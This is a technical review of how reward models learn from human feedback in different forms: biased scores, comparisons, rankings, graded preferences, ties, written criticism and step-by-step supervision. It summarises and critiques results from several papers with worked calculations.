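In reinforcement learning, the learner may not have to estimate accurately how good every action is in order to choose good ones. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a learner that uses a fixed set of human feedback to choose one action in each situation. In the paper's main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and people exaggerate, so the average score is the square of the true reward. An action worth 0.1 then gets an average score of 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

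With this bias, the loss from choosing worse actions can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4) after n scores. With unbiased comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n comparisons. To halve the loss, the learner may therefore need 16 times as many scores but only four times as many comparisons. This worst case occurs when the rewards that matter are close to zero. Near the top of the scale, the same bias makes differences larger and easier to detect.

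The result also assumes that only the scores are biased. When Ji and colleagues apply the same bias to comparisons, in a problem with two actions, comparisons lose their advantage. The ratio of scores needed to comparisons needed is then less than 0.25σ², where σ² measures the noise in the scores. The learner therefore needs fewer scores than comparisons whenever σ² is at most 4, which allows for errors much larger than the whole 0-to-1 scale. But comparisons are also very noisy in this model. The biased rewards differ by at most one point and the rationality coefficient is 1, so the teacher picks the better action at most 73% of the time. A more reliable teacher would make comparisons more competitive with scores.

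Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people are less biased when they compare. Their theorems assume the amount of bias in each format, so they don't establish this conclusion.

### Scores for training robots

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use scores without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. A person watches clips of a simulated robot and puts each one in a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The method, called R4, then trains a reward model in repeated steps:

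1. Pick one clip at random from each of the n classes.
2. Use the reward model to predict the total reward of each clip.
3. Rank the clips by predicted reward. R4 uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually with the predictions, so that the training algorithm can tell in which direction to adjust the model.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class, (1/n) Σ (rank − class)².

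If the ratings contain no errors and some available reward model fits them, the best solutions are exactly the reward models that put the classes in the right order. An earlier rating method pushes all clips in a class toward the same predicted reward, which can rule out the person's true reward function.

Eight people rated clips of two simulated robots. Seven rated Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target, and six rated Hopper, which has one leg. Each person gave 100 ratings for each robot they rated and could choose the number of rating classes, which varied from 4 to 12. The robots learned faster and performed better with R4 than with the earlier rating method. Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they gave no comparisons, so the human data can't show whether ratings or comparisons are better.

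Kharyal and colleagues used a simulated teacher to compare R4, a rating-based method, with three comparison-based methods. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others in three of six simulated robot tasks and reached a higher final performance in four. Each method got the same number of answers, but a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one, so ratings have an advantage when items take a long time to examine. However, the simulated teacher calculated its ratings from the true reward and never changed its standards, so the test left out the main weakness of human ratings. R4 also used its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips, though it did about as well without these features in two of the three tasks where the researchers removed them.

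### Evidence from AI judges and language models

*MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of language-model answers in 47 languages, found that AI models acting as judges in place of people gave much more reliable scores when they saw two answers to the same prompt side by side. This helped more than showing them three graded examples. The judges still scored each answer separately, so the format keeps absolute scores while giving judges a reference point, as a comparison does.

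Zhao and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model to judge paintings using its own answers as feedback. The model's rankings had a correlation of 0.557 with the expert standard after training on its own scores, 0.628 after training on its own comparisons, and 0.709 after training on scores converted from those comparisons. The order in the expert standard came mainly from comparisons, which may have favored training on comparisons.

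*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that feedback for training language models should record how much better one answer is than another, as scores and graded preferences do, and not only which is better. Models trained on such feedback produced answers that evaluators preferred and did better on preference-based benchmarks. A-or-B choices count every improvement equally, though slightly better answers to ten minor prompts may matter less than avoiding one serious mistake.

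## What do rankings and degrees of preference add to RLHF?

A developer who prefers comparisons to scores can still collect more than a single A-or-B choice at a time by asking the teacher to rank several answers to the same prompt or to say how much better one answer is than another. In theory, a ranking of four similar answers gives nearly as much information as four separate comparisons. A degree of preference adds at most a third to the information in a choice between evenly matched answers, but several times as much when one answer is clearly better. With human teachers, the measured benefit of degrees of preference ranges from a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points to about a third fewer errors.

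### Learning from rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The teacher picks the best of K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on until she has placed them all. At each step, she picks answer i with probability

e^(r(i)) / Σ e^(r(j)),

where r is the reward and the sum covers all the answers she has not yet placed. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, she puts the best one first 67% of the time and then orders the other two correctly 73% of the time, so she gives the right ranking 49% of the time. With only two answers, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient of 1.

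Developers can fit a reward model to whole rankings, or they can split each ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes both methods, assuming that people follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of d known features. Under these assumptions, both methods find the true rewards, and the error after n rankings shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of K², where K is the number of answers in each ranking, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. When n is large, fitting whole rankings is more accurate. It also did better in their simulations, where the teacher followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, and its advantage was larger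 with rankings of nine answers than with rankings of four.

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses accuracy because it counts one judgment several times. If the teacher ranks A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C already follows and adds no information. Four answers form six pairs, and six independent choices could carry six bits of information. But four answers have only 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of robot learning with an AI model as the teacher, says that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

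The theorems don't show how many comparisons a ranking replaces, because neither bound improves as K grows. None of these papers calculates the number, but for answers of nearly equal quality it follows from the Plackett–Luce model. The calculation uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the teacher's possible responses depend on the rewards. Doubling the Fisher information halves the variance of the best estimate from a large dataset. A ranking of K similar answers has as much Fisher information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) separate comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs:

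| Answers ranked | Pairs | Most bits possible | Comparisons it is worth, fitted whole | Comparisons it is worth, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

InstructGPT's method therefore wastes only about 6% of the information with four answers and 12% with nine. The larger benefit of rankings is that they save reading time. A teacher who ranks four answers reads four, while 3.8 comparisons of fresh pairs would require her to read seven or eight.

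These figures assume that the teacher fills the last places as carefully as the first, and ranks nine answers as carefully as four. People can't keep many items in mind at once, so Zhu and colleagues analyze only short lists and cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

Asking for a full ranking is also better than asking only for the best option. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared the two over 25 questions in a driving task and a lunar landing game. Learning was significantly faster with full rankings, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. This fits the number of possible answers, which is six when ranking three options and five when choosing among five. The experiment measured how quickly the learner recovered a known reward function, which suggests that the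 teacher was simulated.

The learner must also decide which answers to put in a list. From 100 candidate answers, it can choose nearly four million different sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) look for the sets that would leave the least uncertainty about the reward model as a whole. Checking every set would take too long, so their algorithm searches a random selection of sets at each step.

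Longer rankings, or more of them, won't help if the data hardly cover some answers. When an answer appears in few comparisons, its estimated reward can be much too high by chance, and a system that always picks the answer with the highest estimate will then pick it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which such a system loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons it has. If the system instead subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of answers with little data, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see this as justifying the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point in RLHF.

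### A model of graded preferences

A reward model needs some rule that connects words such as "slightly better" to differences in reward. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the ordered-logit model, which statisticians have long applied to survey answers. Let s be the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. The teacher perceives s plus a random error, and a set of thresholds divides the line of possible values into segments, one for each answer she can give. A scale with seven answers, from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better", has six thresholds. The probability that she gives the answer between thresholds a and b is

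L(b − s) − L(a − s), where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A is better by one point. She then says "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24% and "equal" 20%. In the remaining 18%, she prefers B to some degree. With a single threshold at zero, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, so developers don't have to decide in advance how much more "much better" means than "better". In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring B mirror those for preferring A. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that they must if people's answers don't depend on which of the two comes first.

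### How much a degree can add

Afsharrad and colleagues don't calculate how much information the degree adds, but the Fisher information about s follows from their model. If an answer's segment runs from cumulative probability u to v, it contributes (v − u)(1 − u − v)². Adding up the contributions gives

(1 − Σ pₖ³) / 3,

where pₖ is the probability of the k-th possible answer. With two answers of probability p and 1 − p, this equals p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. On an unlimited scale, every pₖ shrinks toward zero and the information rises to 1/3. The table shows the results, using the thresholds from the example above for the seven-answer scale.

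| Difference in reward | A-or-B choice | Seven possible answers | Unlimited scale | Unlimited scale divided by A-or-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.322 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.319 | 0.333 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.309 | 0.333 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.281 | 0.333 | 7.4 |

When two answers are evenly matched, even a perfect scale gives only a third more information than an A-or-B choice. When they differ by three points, it gives about seven times as much, because the A-or-B choice is then so predictable. A scale with seven options is enough to get most of the benefit in every row of the table. A learner that chooses close pairs therefore has little to gain from degrees of preference, while one that uses random pairs may gain a lot.

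The sevenfold gain is in knowing how much better one answer is than the other. If the learner only needs to know which is better, an A-or-B choice is already right 95% of the time when the answers differ by three points. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the size of the difference can matter too. The choice between a safe action with mediocre results and one that usually works well but is occasionally catastrophic depends on how much worse the catastrophe is. Sizes also help a reward model generalize. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared them.

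The calculation assumes that the teacher's choice and the degree of preference she reports come from the same perception of the difference, that her errors are equally large for every pair, and that the learner knows her thresholds. But people can use degrees differently, just as they do with scores, and a model that uses the same thresholds for everyone then loses part of the gain.

### Ties

The smallest addition to an A-or-B choice is an option to call the answers equal. In the ordered-logit model, this option puts one threshold on each side of zero, which gives the model for ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If teachers call evenly matched answers equal half the time, then by the formula above the option raises the Fisher information from 0.250 to 0.281 for evenly matched answers, and from 0.045 to 0.113 for answers three points apart. The gain is larger for unequal answers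 because even an occasional tie shows that the difference isn't enormous.

Forcing people to choose between two answers can distort the learned rewards. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that people who see no difference pick at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices then underestimates every difference in reward, even with unlimited data, though it still ranks the answers correctly. If people would call two equally good answers a tie half the time, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77 and one of 3 becomes 2.54. In the paper's experiments, language models trained with the tie option did better, but other language models had labeled the ties because the researchers found few human datasets that included them.

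However, people forced to choose may not be choosing at random. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) deliberately left out the tie option so that teachers would look harder for differences. The teachers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score. If teachers could mark ties, they would probably mark some pairs as equal despite having a weak preference.

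In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat ties and degrees of preference as numbers between 0 and 1. When teachers compare response A with response B, a tie counts as 0.5, and "A is slightly better" might count as 0.75. They assume that for each pair, the average of these numbers over all teachers equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, teachers with a tie option could say "better" 60% of the time and "equal" 40%, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

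Under this assumption, A-or-B labels are finer labels with added noise. Tossing a coin for every tie would turn 60% for A and 40% ties back into 80% for A and 20% for B. Liu, Pan and colleagues use this to prove that finer feedback never has a higher Rademacher complexity than A-or-B feedback. This complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee for new data. The theorem doesn't quantify the difference. The assumption fails if people say "equal" too often out of caution. To address this, the researchers suggest telling teachers that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

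The 2024 experiments used two small language models, with one and two billion parameters, and a simulated teacher. An existing reward model estimated the share of people who would prefer each answer, and a program used that estimate to generate labels with different levels of detail. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher reward.

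| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The tie option alone accounts for at least two thirds of the possible gain. But the labels were constructed to satisfy the key assumption, which human labels may not satisfy. In a second experiment with a fixed number of pairs, the best proportion of ties on RewardBench was 25% for one model and 75% for the other, and most of the differences were small. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, since a reward model can fit such data by giving every answer the same reward.

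### Degrees and A-or-B choices from the same people

Developers sometimes collect degrees of preference but make little use of them. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 asked for four degrees, treated the two strongest as the same, and discarded all pairs with the two weakest. The remaining choices are the most likely to be right, but also the least informative.

Wang and colleagues, who work mainly at the chip company Nvidia, tested what the degrees are worth by training reward models on the same human labels with and without them. Three to five people judged each pair of answers and chose among six degrees, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The degree m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The researchers compared three ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs:

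- **Regular** training uses the Bradley–Terry model and ignores m.
- **Margin** training subtracts m from the difference in reward, so that the preferred answer has to lead by more when people strongly prefer it.
- **Scaled** training multiplies the penalty for a poor prediction by m, which is like including a "much better" pair three times.

Regular and margin training both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and scaled training reached 92.7%. When the models started from one that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores, regular training reached 92.7%, margin training 93.0% and scaled training 93.7%. Using the degrees of preference thus added about one percentage point with scaled training, and little or nothing with margin training. Part of the gain may come from relying more on accurate labels, because scaled training gives most weight to strong preferences, which are the least likely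 to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues set the degree of preference for each pair in this dataset by averaging the three most similar judgments and rounding the result. If two teachers say that A is slightly better and one says that B is slightly better, the result is zero, although no teacher could answer "equal". Such zeros made up 22% of the pairs, and the researchers left them out of the training. Individual teachers often disagreed about degrees. Before any filtering, their weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.489, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

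Agreement between people can indicate the strength of a preference better than the strength they state. Kaufmann and colleagues compared these two measures on MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers judged pairs of language-model answers, with four judgments for each pair. Their method applies the Plackett–Luce model to comparisons instead of answers. It ranks a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger differences in reward. To allow for people who use words differently, it can restrict each group to one person's comparisons.

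When the ranking came from people's own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear", accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench rose by only 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training, a difference that was not statistically significant with 30 training runs per method (p = 0.414). When the ranking came from how many of the four people agreed, accuracy rose by 3.0 points, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry training. Measuring agreement takes several people per pair, so 30% fewer pairs does not mean 30% fewer human judgments than asking one person about each pair. But many datasets already contain several judgments per pair, and for those the method requires no extra labeling.

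Response times, which should be shorter for strong preferences, didn't help on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the crowdworkers' times were misleading because the workers also had to write justifications and fill in other ratings. In simulations where response times followed a known pattern, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data.

### Testing the ordered-logit model

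Afsharrad and colleagues tested their model on two Nvidia datasets with human labels, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, using three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared three versions of their method with three earlier ones: margin training, scaled training and "soft labels", which assign each degree a fixed probability such as 0.75. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark that includes more subtle differences between answers. Two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks make twelve tests. Averaging the twelve published accuracies for each method gives these results:

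| Method | Average accuracy | Tests in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold penalty | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered-logit model did best overall, but its accuracy in individual tests ranged from 3.9 points below that of the best earlier method to 4.1 points above it. The other two versions of the new method also learn their thresholds from the data, but on average they did worse than scaled and margin training. Learning the thresholds therefore isn't enough by itself to improve on the older methods.

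Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. When they altered the degrees of preference in the training data, a model trained with 75% of them altered scored 80.8% on RewardBench, and one trained with all of them altered scored 84.6%. More errors are unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of nearly four points may well arise by chance.

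All six methods in the table use degrees of preference, so these tests can't show whether graded labels are better than A-or-B labels. The paper makes that comparison only once, with one language model trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the reward model trained on A-or-B labels made 433 errors and the symmetric ordered-logit model made 282, or 35% fewer. In the Nvidia experiment on much the same labels, scaled training reduced the error rate by about 14%, from 8.5% to 7.3%, but Nvidia's language model was far larger and made fewer errors to begin with.

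Pairs labeled zero, meaning that the two answers are about equally good, may explain part of the 35%. The HelpSteer2 training set has 8,677 pairs with them and 6,766 without them. The ordered-logit model can learn from these ties, but a Bradley–Terry model has no natural way to use them. Separating the value of the ties from the value of the finer distinctions would require a comparison with a model trained using soft labels of 0.5 for the ties and no other degrees of preference.

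The ordered-logit model also predicts the degree of preference, though not very accurately. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, it gave exactly the right degree 29.7% of the time and was within one step 72.5% of the time. The three earlier methods, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Judging by the distribution of degrees that Wang and colleagues report, always answering "equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time, which is better than the earlier methods but worse than the ordered-logit model.

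### Smaller errors or smaller numbers?

Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize the size of the errors more than their number. When the A-or-B model preferred the wrong answer, it scored that answer higher by 3.83 points on average and by up to 20. For the ordered-logit model, the average was 0.50 points, 87% less, and the maximum was about 2.5. They conclude that the ordered-logit model's remaining errors are mostly close calls, and that the model is safer for reinforcement learning, where a confident mistake can do great harm.

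At least part of this difference may come from the scale of the rewards. A reward model can often fit its training data better by scaling up all its rewards, which makes it more confident about pairs it already gets right. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the same happens in their own model if it assigns every training pair the right degree of preference, since rewards and thresholds can then grow together without limit. They prevent this by adding a penalty for large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small. In their training runs with this penalty, preferred answers to new prompts had rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2. The Bradley–Terry model has no thresholds to penalize. One of Wang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry models gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

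Dividing all the A-or-B model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 points without changing any of its 433 mistakes. A fairer evaluation would divide each model's errors by its typical difference in reward, or compare the A-or-B model with a version whose rewards are also kept small.

The large errors are still a fault of the A-or-B model as trained. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 3.83 points for the wrong answer means the model gives that answer a 98% chance of being the better one, and a lead of 20 points puts the chance near 100%. But developers may be able to correct this overconfidence more easily by rescaling the rewards after training than by collecting graded labels.

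### What happens when the degrees are wrong

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how well the symmetric ordered-logit model withstands errors by altering the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways. In the first test, they moved labels one step up or down at random. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they altered every label, compared with 84.3% for the original data. In the second, they replaced labels with ones chosen at random from the seven possible labels. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them.

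The first test is much easier than it sounds, because a one-step error turns "slightly better" into "better" or "equal", never into the opposite preference. The errors also go up and down equally often, so they largely cancel out, although the paper calls them systematic. A teacher who always overstates her preferences would be a better test of systematic error. The ordered-logit model might handle her well, because it can move its thresholds outward to match.

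Replacing half of all labels at random reverses about 21% of the preferences, because three of the seven labels favor the other answer. That is a severe test, and the model still learned a good deal. But Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a model on A-or-B labels with the same errors, so these results don't show whether degrees of preference made the learner more or less robust to reversed preferences.

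## How much faster can a system learn from written criticism and corrections?

In theory, written criticism can reduce the attempts a learner needs on a five-step task from 100,000 to about 50, and corrections can reduce them to about five. The reduction is this large only compared with learning from an all-or-nothing signal, and only if the learner interprets the text correctly. Language models trained on text feedback have outperformed models trained on rewards alone, but programs or other language models wrote that feedback, so these results don't show how much faster models would learn from human criticism.

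### Learning without seeing the reward

Suppose the film recommender suggests one film at a time, and the teacher replies with a comment instead of a label. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each action, here a recommendation, has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only the comment, not the reward. The learner tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total reward lost by not taking the best action every time.

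The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the teacher, such as "she enjoys fantasy films made since 2000". It can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each film would earn. It also has a verifier, which checks a hypothesis against a comment and returns a loss of 0 if the two are compatible and up to 1 if they conflict, so the learner doesn't need to predict what the teacher will write.

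If a user responds to a suggested 1950s film with "I wanted something newer", the hypothesis "she only enjoys classics" gets a high loss. The hypotheses "she enjoys recent fantasy films" and "she enjoys recent comedies" both get a loss of 0, which means only that the comment doesn't contradict them.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on all earlier attempts. The reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit that feedback but predict different rewards for the current attempt.

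Formally, take two hypotheses η and η′ and earlier actions a₁ to aₙ. Let ℓ be the verifier's loss, and let O be the feedback that the teacher would give if η′ were true. The feedback fails to separate the two hypotheses at scale ε if

Σ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²,

where the sum covers the earlier actions and ℓ_min(aᵢ) is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis gets on the same feedback. A new action a is independent of the earlier ones if some pair of hypotheses satisfies this condition but predicts rewards for a that differ by more than ε. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at ε or some larger scale.

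The name comes from the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the new dimension is no larger than the eluder dimension, up to a rescaling of the loss, if the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Under that condition, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards. Comparisons don't meet the condition, because they don't determine the absolute level of the rewards.

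A problem can have a large dimension and still be easy to learn. If every comment names the best film but reveals nothing about the others, the dimension can be infinite, yet the learner needs only one comment. No one can estimate the dimension for a real language model. Researchers use it to reason about designs, as *RetroAgent* (2026) does for an agent that stores lessons from its own attempts.

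### Five steps with ten options each

In the main example, a learner must find a solution with L steps, choosing each step from S options. Exactly one option is right at each step, and the reward is 1 if all the steps are right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of the dimension for four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the most wrong attempts a sensible learner can make with ten options and five steps.

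| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10, L = 5 | Most wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Sᴸ | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | SL | 50 | 45 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 5 |
| All the right steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With right-or-wrong feedback, each failure rules out a single solution. If the teacher identifies the first wrong step, each failure rules out one option at that step and confirms every step before it. The learner can then work out the steps in order, trying at most nine wrong options at each. A correction gives the learner the right option immediately, so the number of options no longer affects how many attempts the learner needs.

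The table counts attempts but not the teacher's work. In the worst case, she must supply five correct steps whether she gives five corrections or one demonstration, so the demonstration saves rounds of interaction but no writing. The lower rows also require her to know more. For example, many people can spot the first mistake in a proof without being able to repair it.

The exponential gap comes from the all-or-nothing reward, not from the use of words. A learner told only the number of correct steps could change one step at a time and see whether the number rose or fell. It would also make at most 45 wrong attempts. If the teacher marked every wrong step, the learner could test a new option at all five steps at once and would make at most nine wrong attempts.

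### HELiX

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, which repeats three steps:

1. Keep every hypothesis whose average loss on the feedback so far is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis and action that promise the highest reward, take that action and collect the feedback.

The second step prevents needless exploration when the hypotheses agree on what to do, even if they disagree about much else. The third step is optimistic. The chosen action either earns the predicted reward or produces feedback that may let the learner rule out the hypothesis that predicted it.

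Over T attempts, the regret is at most of the order of

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can meaningfully tell apart. The average regret per attempt therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4), and halving this guarantee takes 16 times as many attempts. If the loss is a squared error, the rate improves to 1/√T and halving takes four times as many. Lowering d from 50 to 5 reduces the attempts needed for a given guarantee by a factor of 100 in the general case and ten in the squared-error case.

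The practical version uses a language model for every part. At each turn the model writes three hypotheses and the best action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on two games with up to 20 turns. In Battleship, the player searches a grid for three hidden ships and learns whether each shot hit. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers safe squares, each of which shows how many mines are next to it.

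HELiX earned more total reward in both games than the same model writing one hypothesis and one action per turn. It also did better than a version without the second step. But it used 4.0 times as many tokens as the simpler method in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The game program gave all the players the same feedback, so the games test a way of using feedback and can't show how much a system saves by getting richer feedback.

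### Can the learner trust its own interpretation?

The guarantee assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and judge rewards under each hypothesis, that the truth is among its hypotheses, and that the feedback is unbiased. Feedback is unbiased if, for every action, the true hypothesis has the lowest loss on average. Occasional misreadings are allowed if they don't consistently favor a false hypothesis.

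A teacher can easily break the third assumption. Suppose she dislikes black-and-white films but always writes "too old". The hypothesis "she dislikes old films" then fits her comments better than the true one, and more comments make the system more confident in the wrong hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has an average loss up to Δ above the minimum, the bound gains a term of order √Δ per attempt, which never shrinks. If Δ is 1%, that term is about a tenth of the maximum reward, ignoring constants.

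Xu and colleagues checked part of this by hand in ten Battleship games and found that the model's hypotheses included the true one at 96% of the steps. At that rate, if the failures were independent, the true hypothesis would be missing at least once in 56% of 20-turn games. The practical version can recover because it writes new hypotheses every turn, whereas the algorithm in the theorem never restores a hypothesis it has eliminated. Model-written hypotheses can also be wrong. One published transcript includes hypotheses about where a two-cell ship might lie, although the game's description lists only ships of three, four and five cells.

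A more cautious learner can test its interpretation of a comment before relying on it. TRACE, the algorithm in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), infers a possible requirement from each comment. If the teacher writes "I wanted something from the 90s", TRACE recommends several films made in the 1990s and adopts that requirement only if none of her replies contradicts it.

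If the comments name requirements, the number of tests TRACE needs grows with K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the lowest chance that an informative comment reveals a missing one. If they don't, TRACE has to test candidates blindly, and the number of tests grows with the number of candidates, H. With 1,000 candidates, five true requirements and p at one half, TRACE needs on the order of ten tests with such comments and 1,000 without them, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a controlled film-recommendation task, TRACE met the user's requirements 73% of the time when it could try 20 recommendations and 86% when it could try 60. With the same feedback and limits, the best prompting methods did so 42% and 48% of the time.

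The second theorem assumes that the learner never extracts a false requirement. In experiments that included false requirements, TRACE was more robust than a learner that adopted every requirement immediately, as long as TRACE could detect contradictions reliably. A false contradiction is more harmful than a false requirement, because a single one makes TRACE reject the requirement it is testing. If 5% of replies seemed to contradict a true requirement, TRACE would reject it within ten tests 40% of the time.

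### Is it worth checking every step?

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result. Checking each step takes people much more work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of solutions to mathematical problems, then used these judgments to train a verifier that estimates whether a solution is right. The verifier improved performance by about 8% over outcome supervision, for which a program could check the final answers.

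In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that outcome supervision is not inherently much harder to learn from than step-by-step supervision. They consider a fixed collection of n solutions with H steps each, where a solution's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. A learner that sees only the totals can fit a model of step rewards that add up to those totals.

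The obvious danger is that errors cancel. The model might overrate one step and underrate another, get every total right, and then fail on a solution that combines the steps differently. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen often if many solutions pass through the same intermediate state. Different beginnings then lead to that state and different endings follow it, so a model that badly misjudged some of the beginnings would get some of the totals wrong. The error in the predicted value of any new way of acting is at most of the order of

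H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward models the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The coverage coefficient C compares how often the new way of acting takes a step in a given state with how often that step appears there in the data. It is the largest such ratio over all steps and states.

In the ten-option example, suppose the data contain random solutions and the reward is the share of right steps. A perfect solver takes each right step ten times as often as it appears in the data, so C is 10. The full correct solution is 100,000 times as common in the solver's output as in the data, but the bound doesn't depend on that ratio.

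This result is compatible with the exponential gap because the gap arises when the reward is all-or-nothing. A right fourth step then earns nothing if the second is wrong, so the reward isn't a sum of separate contributions. To fit such a reward into the theorem, we can let each state include all the earlier steps and give the whole reward at the last state. But then the last state contains the entire solution, and C is 100,000 again. Jia and colleagues point out the same effect in language models, whose state at each token is all the text so far. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model can learn nearly as well from outcomes as from step checks.

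They also assume that the data already contain the useful steps. A learner that collects its own data has to find those steps first, and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that per-step feedback can then have an exponential advantage. The critic in Xu and colleagues' example also gives the location of the mistake, which the reward doesn't include.

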